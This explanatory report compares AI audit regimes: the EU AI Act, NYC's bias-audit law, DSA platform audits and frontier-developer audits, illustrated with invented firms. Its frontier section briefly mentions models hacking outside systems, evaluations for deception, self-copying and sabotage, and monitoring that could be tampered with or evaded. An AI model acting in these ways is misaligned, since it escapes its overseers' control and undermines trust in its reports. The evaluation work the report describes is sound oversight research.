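For the ranking tool, Tarnwick would follow Annex VI, which has three steps:

1. Check that the quality management system meets Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation and judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.
3. Verify that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

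Tarnwick would then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. In audit terms, the declaration is a management assertion that no outsider has to test before the sale.

Under Annex VII, a notified body (a certifier designated by a member state) examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can demand access to the model only when other ways of checking have proved insufficient. It returns for periodic audits.

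The Act's preamble justifies giving outside bodies a limited role, at least at first, on the grounds that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. That is a fair concern, since a certifier who doesn't understand the ranking tool would add little but cost. But self-assessment leaves the decision to the company that wants to sell the product. The main safeguard is that authorities can later demand the file and the data, and can fine a provider that broke its duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). This gives Tarnwick a reason to be honest, but an applicant may already have missed out on a job by the time anyone checks.

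### The state of the quality management standard

A company can satisfy Article 17 more easily by following a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume the company complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers.

The standard for Article 17 began as the draft prEN 18286, dated 30 October 2025. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how the draft turned the article into controls that companies can put in place and audit. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the final version in July as the first published standard supporting the Act.

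Publication alone does not create the presumption. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, noted in a later update to its guide that the standard had still not been cited in the Official Journal. Until it is, Tarnwick can use EN 18286 as a detailed checklist but must be ready to show separately that it meets Article 17.

The citation would cover only the quality management system and the basic duty to prepare technical documentation. It would not establish that the ranking tool is accurate. Nor would it alone let a maker of emotion recognition software avoid a notified body, because that option also depends on standards for the system's other requirements.

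### New York's hiring law and the impact ratio

New York City's law covers much less than the EU's but always requires an outside auditor. *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

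These duties fall on the employer. If a phone company in New York used Tarnwick's ranking tool, the phone company would need the audit, although Tarnwick would hold most of the data. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for either company or have a financial interest in either one.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The city's rules give an example with these figures:

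| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 48.0 / 48.0 = 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 47.0 / 48.0 = 0.98 |

The auditor repeats the calculation by race and ethnicity, and then for combinations such as Asian women. Some of these groups are so small that selecting one more person can change the ratio substantially. In the city's example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, against 52.2% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids this instability, but the audit then gives no ratio for them.

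Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the ratio, though employers often compare it with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, but it might well face a claim under other discrimination laws.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a disparity at the employer's own cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are men. That is 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33, but the law does not require the auditor to calculate this second ratio.

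### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Few employers seem to have posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, with 11 employers posting both.

According to the study, nobody can know how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer might not use a tool that the law covers. It might have posted its audit on an obscure page, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have decided that the law does not cover its tool.

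That last decision depends on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output. Suppose two phone companies use the same version of Tarnwick's ranking tool. The first counts the score more heavily than any other criterion, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and an interview equal weight, so it probably doesn't. An applicant can't tell from the companies' websites which one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

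The researchers could not calculate a compliance rate because they did not know how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance with the posting rule if only 20 employers used a covered tool, but 6% if 300 did. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit cannot be read as either compliance or a breach.

Employers also have a reason to keep poor results private. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a continuing violation, or about $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. *Null Compliance* cites a companion study in which several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors in those interviews thought that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386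 ratios in the published audits were that low. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search.

### Missing data in the published audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found more low ratios in a later and larger collection. Of 116 audits published up to November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios (about 30 on average in the first study), and a single low one is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

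Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several audits, more applicants had missing data than complete data. The auditor must report how many people have missing data but leaves them out of the ratios.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratio for each group. They assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to that group, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

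lowest rate = selected / (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

Each group's ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the reported ratio for them is 0.84. The example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 26.6% (170 / 640), if the tool selected none of the 250, or as high as 65.6% (420 / 640), if it selected them all. Divided by the highest reported rate, 51.7% for White applicants, these rates give a ratio anywhere between 0.51 and 1.27.

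On this assumption, 70% of the ratios across the real audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Even at 28%, a reported ratio of 0.84 is weak evidence of equal treatment.

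Auditors have told researchers in interviews that some clients had no data on sex or race, so they guessed. One client assumed that half its applicants were women. Others had trouble getting data from the vendor, which the law does not require to provide any.

If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use data from other employers or test data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores can give a ratio close to 1 without revealing anything about the tool. When an audit pooled data from several employers, readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted it. A phone company using Tarnwick's ranking tool, for example, could post good results that came mostly from hospitals and banks.

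The rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Auditors may also leave out certain periods of historical data, provided the report discloses this. A dishonest auditor could therefore try several periods and report the most flattering one.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

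In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One likely reason is that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

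DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality, methods and auditor independence. Nobody has fully investigated them. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, attribute the difference partly to gaps in DCWP's review criteria.

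The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. So neither review covered employers that had not posted an audit, where the most serious breaches may be.

DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence means little, because most callers cannot reach the department, so it would receive few complaints whether or not employers obeyed the law. DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it.

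The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube and TikTok. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must reach a reasonable level of assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants offer.

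The audits cover many duties that have little to do with AI, such as complaint handling, but also cover recommendation algorithms, which choose the next video or post a user sees. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. It must also assess and reduce the "systemic" risks its algorithms create, for example to children's mental health.

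An auditor can test the profiling duty fairly directly by opening several accounts with different histories, switching to the alternative feed and checking whether the histories still affect it. The risk duty is much harder to audit, because the DSA does not specify how much harm a feed may cause.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the draft rules for these audits, under which auditors would consider three kinds of risk when planning their work. For the alternative feed, inherent risk is the chance that it uses profiling. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss the profiling, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. A platform that updates its algorithm every day and has few internal checks therefore needs more testing.

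*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the DSA's three forms of opinion: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do, and must justify any recommendation it rejects. Google published such a response to its second yearly audit. Auditors can also decline to give a conclusion, which is called a disclaimer, but they must explain why.

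### How the opinions spread

Most platforms have failed at least part of their audit. In the first round in late 2024, all 19 audited services except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The second round, a year later, covered 23 services, of which 21 had published reports. Nineteen of those 21 received a negative opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

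These auditors were much more willing to criticise a paying client than PwC had been in its assessments of Facebook. But a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that sends some notices late can receive the same overall result as one that ignores the DSA. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative than the overall opinion.

Auditors often reach negative conclusions where the duty is concrete. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, found that platforms most often failed Article 16(5), which requires them to promptly tell people who report illegal content about the decision and how to challenge it. In the second round, 43% of audit reports were negative on this point and another 19% were positive with comments. An auditor can test this duty by sampling 60 user reports and checking the date and wording of each reply.

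Conclusions on systemic risk were much more favourable. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) summarised auditors' first-round opinions on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce these risks. Most opinions were positive or positive with comments, and only X (formerly Twitter) received negative ones.

Platforms may have handled these duties better, but another possible explanation is that auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a video platform might identify the risk that its algorithm shows dieting videos to anxious teenagers, and list parental controls as the countermeasure. Its paperwork would be in order, but the auditor would not have learned whether teenagers now see fewer of these videos.

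DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance, much as Facebook's managers wrote the criteria for PwC. Because these benchmarks are published, outsiders can object to any that are too easy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, found that the first assessments and audits said little about platform design and were vague about their data, metrics and methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examined reports on platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, found that the auditors' methods were inconsistent and that their evaluations of AI systems lacked technical depth.

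### What auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, auditors issued four disclaimers on systemic risk duties, all for providers that the European Commission was investigating over those duties. Auditors have good reason to be cautious in this position, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. But the public then receives no audit conclusion on the duties that most worried the Commission.

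The disclaimers also make it harder to judge the auditors' work. The clearest sign of a weak audit would be a Commission decision that a platform had broken a duty during a period when its auditor had found it compliant with that duty. If the auditor gave no opinion on the duty, the decision cannot contradict the audit.

Clear cases of this kind are hard to find. By KPMG's count after the second round, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Five of the investigations had led to preliminary findings and three had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine. Preliminary findings are not decisions, and commitments settle a case without establishing a breach.

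Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* notes that the fine was against X and that the US government denounced it. The fine concerned X's paid "verified" badges, its register of advertisements and researchers' access to data. X was the only platform with negative conclusions on systemic risk in the first round of audits, so its auditor had not given it a clean report overall. With only one fine to study, the lack of a contradiction is very weak evidence that the audits are reliable.

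### How the three laws compare

The table compares the AI Act's self-assessment route with the other two laws.

| | EU AI Act, Annex VI | Local Law 144 | DSA, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider's own staff can examine everything | The auditor depends on data from the employer and the vendor | The platform must give the auditor all relevant data and answer questions |
| Criteria | Detailed requirements, but the provider chooses and justifies its metrics | A fixed formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, with benchmarks that platforms partly define |
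| Publicity | An entry in a public database; authorities can request the technical file | A summary on each employer's website, with no central collection | The audit report, with redactions, and the platform's response |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, once the duties apply | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but few enforcement actions | Commission investigations and fines of up to 6% of turnover |

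The rules that would apply to Tarnwick's ranking tool in Paris and New York have opposite weaknesses. In Paris, Tarnwick could assess the tool itself, but would have to consider accuracy, data, oversight and security. New York would require an outside auditor, who would need to check only how often the tool favoured some groups over others. A tool that ranked applicants at random would do well in that audit, since it would treat all groups much the same. Tarnwick would struggle to justify such a tool's accuracy under the AI Act, but would have to do so only if someone asked to see the file.

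The laws also differ in how easily an outsider can notice missing evidence. The Commission publishes a list of designated platforms, so anyone could see that Temu's and XNXX's reports were absent from the second round. New York has no list of employers that use covered tools. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by requiring providers to document any decision that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and to show their reasons to authorities on request. Tarnwick could not use this exception, because a tool that profiles people in these areas is always high-risk.

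Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency for publication in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing a bad audit with a better one, as some could now do by posting the new version at the same web address. It would not reveal employers that never commissioned an audit, so New York could also require every large employer to state whether it uses a covered tool and, if it considers a tool exempt, to explain why. The statement would only be a signed attestation, but the city would have a specific claim to check and could penalise the employer if it was false.

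Connecticut's new law on hiring tools draws on New York's and takes effect on 1 October 2027. Cunningham and Witt explain that it requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims, so employers in Connecticut can hope that careful testing will help their defence. New York employers have to publish their results and may worry mainly that someone will use the results against them.

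## Auditing the safety practices of frontier AI developers

Tarnwick can test its own billing agent, but it has to take its supplier's word for how safely the agent's underlying model was trained. That supplier is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have mostly evaluated their own technology, but in September 2026 several of them promised the US government that outsiders would check their safety controls.

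### The White House accord

Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that the accord asks each company to set up:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
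2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore such warnings if a board committee received them directly. Large companies have long organised their financial controls in much the same way.

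The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The task force meant to put it into practice has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

In early December, the companies agreed on a schedule. By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the dates is also awkward, because an auditor hired in December may have no standards to test against until late January. If the company then writes those standards alone, it will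 be choosing the criteria for its own audit, as Facebook's managers did for PwC.

The administration argues that cooperation works better than rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke of preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

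Starting with voluntary audits has some merit. Nobody has settled how to audit a frontier developer, and a voluntary round could show which methods work before Congress writes one into law. The accord acknowledges that laws may follow, but until they do, a company that hires a weak auditor breaks no rule. Its main risk would come from publicly overstating what it had done, since the FTC can pursue deceptive claims.

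Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, the audit firm that collects evidence for AIUC-1 certificates. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report on them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. But the objection is sound, because under the accord such a report would count the same as a year-long investigation.

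### Compliance reviews and model evaluations

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both compliance reviews and model evaluations. Compliance reviews check whether a company did what it said it would do, while model evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack.

A compliance review needs written commitments to test against. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), twelve companies had published one by May 2025.

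Ostrand, an invented developer, supplies Tarnwick's model. In its framework, Ostrand promises to test each new model on a set of hacking tasks before release, and to withhold any model that completes more than 60% of them until extra safeguards are in place. The latest model completes 55%, so Ostrand releases it. An outside evaluator then gives the same model better tools and more time, and it completes 70%.

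A compliance review would find that Ostrand kept its promise, even though the model evaluation shows that the model is more dangerous than Ostrand believed. Conversely, if Ostrand had skipped the test on a weak model, it would have broken its framework without putting anyone in danger. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews and model evaluations from an adequacy review, which would assess whether 60% is a sensible limit and whether Ostrand's test is good enough to measure it.

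A customer who hears that "independent experts assessed the model" should therefore ask which question they answered.

### Internal audit at a frontier developer

The internal team in the accord resembles an internal audit function, which most large listed companies and banks already have. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how one could work at a frontier developer. A chief audit executive would propose a yearly audit plan for the board to approve.

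Auditors can examine safety practices at three levels. At the model level, they check whether tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should. At the system level, they check, for example, who can copy the model's weights and whether monitoring would detect misuse. At the governance level, they check who decides whether to release a model and what those people know at the time.

Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, because committees change more slowly than models. But an auditor who reads only a company's policies can judge its practices too favorably. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched, which attackers then exploited.

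The sample plan in the study allots 100 days to the company's tests of hacking capability, 100 to the classifiers that block dangerous outputs and 80 to incident response. It also includes an example finding, in which the company had deleted the conversations around an incident under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated them. The remedy is to keep flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. An outside evaluator who only sent the model questions could not have found this problem.

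Staffing such a team is difficult because the people who best understand Ostrand's hacking test are the ones who wrote it, and they should not audit their own work. A company can require a gap of a year or so before anyone audits something they helped build, but only a few people may have the skills to audit it. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company and bringing in outside specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees, but the specialists may have to rely on what those employees tell them.

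### How a compliance review would run

The reviewer starts with criteria. Homewood and colleagues describe three options: apply the framework as written, translate it into a list of controls, or translate it into processes and rate how mature each one is. For Ostrand's promise about hacking tests, the list of controls might read:

- Staff run the hacking test on the exact version that Ostrand will release.
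- Someone outside the development team checks the score.
- If the score is above 60%, the release system blocks the model until the safety committee records that the safeguards work.

Many real commitments are harder to turn into testable criteria. OpenAI's first framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and Anthropic's framework stated in 2025 that the company "may" seek outside experts' views before final decisions, a commitment it would meet whether or not it sought them. When a commitment is too vague to test, the reviewer should report that, because it is more informative than a pass.

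The auditor next needs access to evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into four groups, ranging from organisation charts and published policies, through internal reports and staff interviews, to codebases and monitoring systems. From the documents alone, the auditor can establish only how Ostrand intends to govern itself.

Gomez and colleagues list the evidence an auditor would need for reasonable assurance, with a sample test for each item. The table shows six of these items and what each test might reveal at Ostrand.

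| Evidence | Test | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find decisions that the framework stopped or changed | Whether the framework has ever cost Ostrand anything |
| Limits on acceptable risk | Compare release decisions with the stated limits | A model released at 63% under an undocumented exception |
| Board and committee minutes | Look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | An objection that nobody answered |
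| Model weights | Compare the fingerprints of the tested and released versions | A last round of training after the test |
| Reports of simulated attacks on the model | Check that fixes address the cause of a failure and not only the prompt that exposed it | A filter that blocks one wording of a dangerous request |
| Incident reports | Check that each incident led to suitable changes | The same failure three times in a year |

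None of these tests is conclusive on its own. If the framework has never stopped a release, Ostrand's models may all have been safe, or managers may have adjusted the tests until each model passed. The reviewer could tell which by checking early test results and asking the reasons for any change in method. Unredacted minutes also matter because objections are what a company would most want to black out.

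Tarnwick makes 240 changes a year, but a frontier developer has far fewer releases to sample. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major frontier model comes out roughly every 110 days, or about three a year for a company that keeps this pace. The reviewer should examine all three. Even then, if they were a random sample of Ostrand's releases in general, three clean results could not rule out a failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The reviewer gains more by following each release through every test, meeting and late change than by counting releases.

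The small number also affects timing. An annual reviewer may discover a skipped test after Ostrand has released two more models. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by an event. A check just before each major release would find the skipped test while Ostrand could still act on it.

Finally, the reviewer reports. Homewood and colleagues set out three packages of choices that a company could adopt:

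| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a model evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Sources | Documents about how the company is organised | Those, plus internal procedures and interviews | All four groups of sources |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
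| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to any release | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |

The minimalist package would be cheap and would disturb nobody. It would also let Ostrand announce an independent review without publishing the result or acting on it, so Tarnwick would learn almost nothing from the announcement. The middle package is a reasonable minimum for a company that wants outsiders to rely on the review.

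### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. The scale is useful because it ties each conclusion to the access the auditors had. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

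| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some with safety filters off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
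| AAL-2 | At least several months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and to internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
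| AAL-4 | Continuous; inspections of hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced visits by several independent teams | The company obeyed agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They want AAL-4 mainly for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

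For compliance, the largest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and cannot detect a gap between its documents and its practice, so the work is mostly a model evaluation. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the release records and interviews people about how they make decisions in practice. The accord asks the outside auditor to assess whether controls are working, which requires something close to AAL-2. Such an audit takes at least several months, so a company that hires its auditor on 31 December could hardly have a result before the spring of 2027.

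At AAL-2 the auditor also checks that the model under test is the one customers use. One method is to record a statistical signature of how the audited model tends to answer a set of prompts, then compare it with the public version's answers. This check would be useful to Tarnwick, which can currently log only the version name that Ostrand reports.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to include a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If Ostrand retrained its model in March, a February finding about the model's hacking ability would expire, while a finding about the board committee could stand.

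### Reviews that have taken place

Most outside work so far has been model evaluation. Gomez and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that developers commissioned tests of particular capabilities and obtained ISO and SOC 2 reports on security, but that there was little evidence of anyone checking compliance with safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such compliance reviews.

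Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, examined OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. OpenAI let Apollo read the models' hidden chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, but limited how many it could request. The limit made it harder for anyone to use the reasoning to copy the models, but it also reduced the number of cases Apollo could study, which would make rare deception harder to find.

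METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 the same year. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about its training. Some of METR's conclusions depended on these statements by management. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. An accountant who gave a client that power over an audit opinion would not be independent, although the approval requirement does not mean that OpenAI's staff changed the findings.

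The closest thing to a review of a company's own safety case came in October 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed with that conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Gomez and colleagues write that METR relied mainly on responses to detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the underlying evidence, but they cite METR's report on GPT-5, so they may be describing the method of that review instead. In either case, METR assessed an argument about a model and did not test whether Anthropic had followed its framework throughout the year.

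Developers have published a few compliance findings about themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several ways it had fallen short of its framework during the first year, including finishing one set of evaluations three days late. It considered the risk to safety minimal. Such a disclosure deserves some trust, like a declared exception in a signed attestation, but readers could not tell what other shortfalls an outsider with the same records would have reported.

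### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A false or misleading statement about compliance with the framework is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

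SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the reasons as far as they can and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later recover what was redacted. The state would first need a reason to investigate, which may come more often from employees, whom SB 53 protects when they report dangers, than from the published documents.

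The law may also encourage developers to make vague promises. If Ostrand promises to hold back any model that scores above 60%, releasing one at 63% breaks the law, but if it promises only to "take high scores into account", it can release almost any model. An outside reviewer who listed the untestable promises would make the vagueness harder to hide.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to resemble California's law more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Like California's law, the act does not require an independent audit.

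In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's eighth commitment requires companies to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal auditors could do that work. The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test models, unless a company can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers that do not sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

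US federal measures have so far focused on models. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Such an assessment could reveal a dangerous capability, but it would not show whether the developer had followed its own framework. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law the same week, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also had a bipartisan draft. OpenAI's version would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026).

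Two other proposals concern who would oversee the auditors. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. American accountants oversaw their own audit quality until Enron and other scandals led Congress to create the PCAOB in 2002. That history favours the second proposal, although an industry body could begin work sooner.

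### How much auditors should see

Developers have good reasons to limit reviewers' access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and records of simulated attacks may contain instructions that would help real attackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers suppliers of every kind, so it is weak evidence about reviewers. Still, each new person with access adds some risk.

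Reviewers can do much of a compliance review without access to the most dangerous material. They can check that Ostrand tested the version it released by comparing fingerprints of the tested and released models, without holding the weights. Minutes and release approvals are commercially sensitive, but banks and arms manufacturers show comparable records to auditors under confidentiality agreements. For the rest, Gomez and colleagues suggest two tiers of access. General auditors would read policies and governance records on ordinary company systems. A few technical specialists would examine test results and incident data in a "clean room", on computers that have no outside connection and prevent copying, while software logs everything they open.

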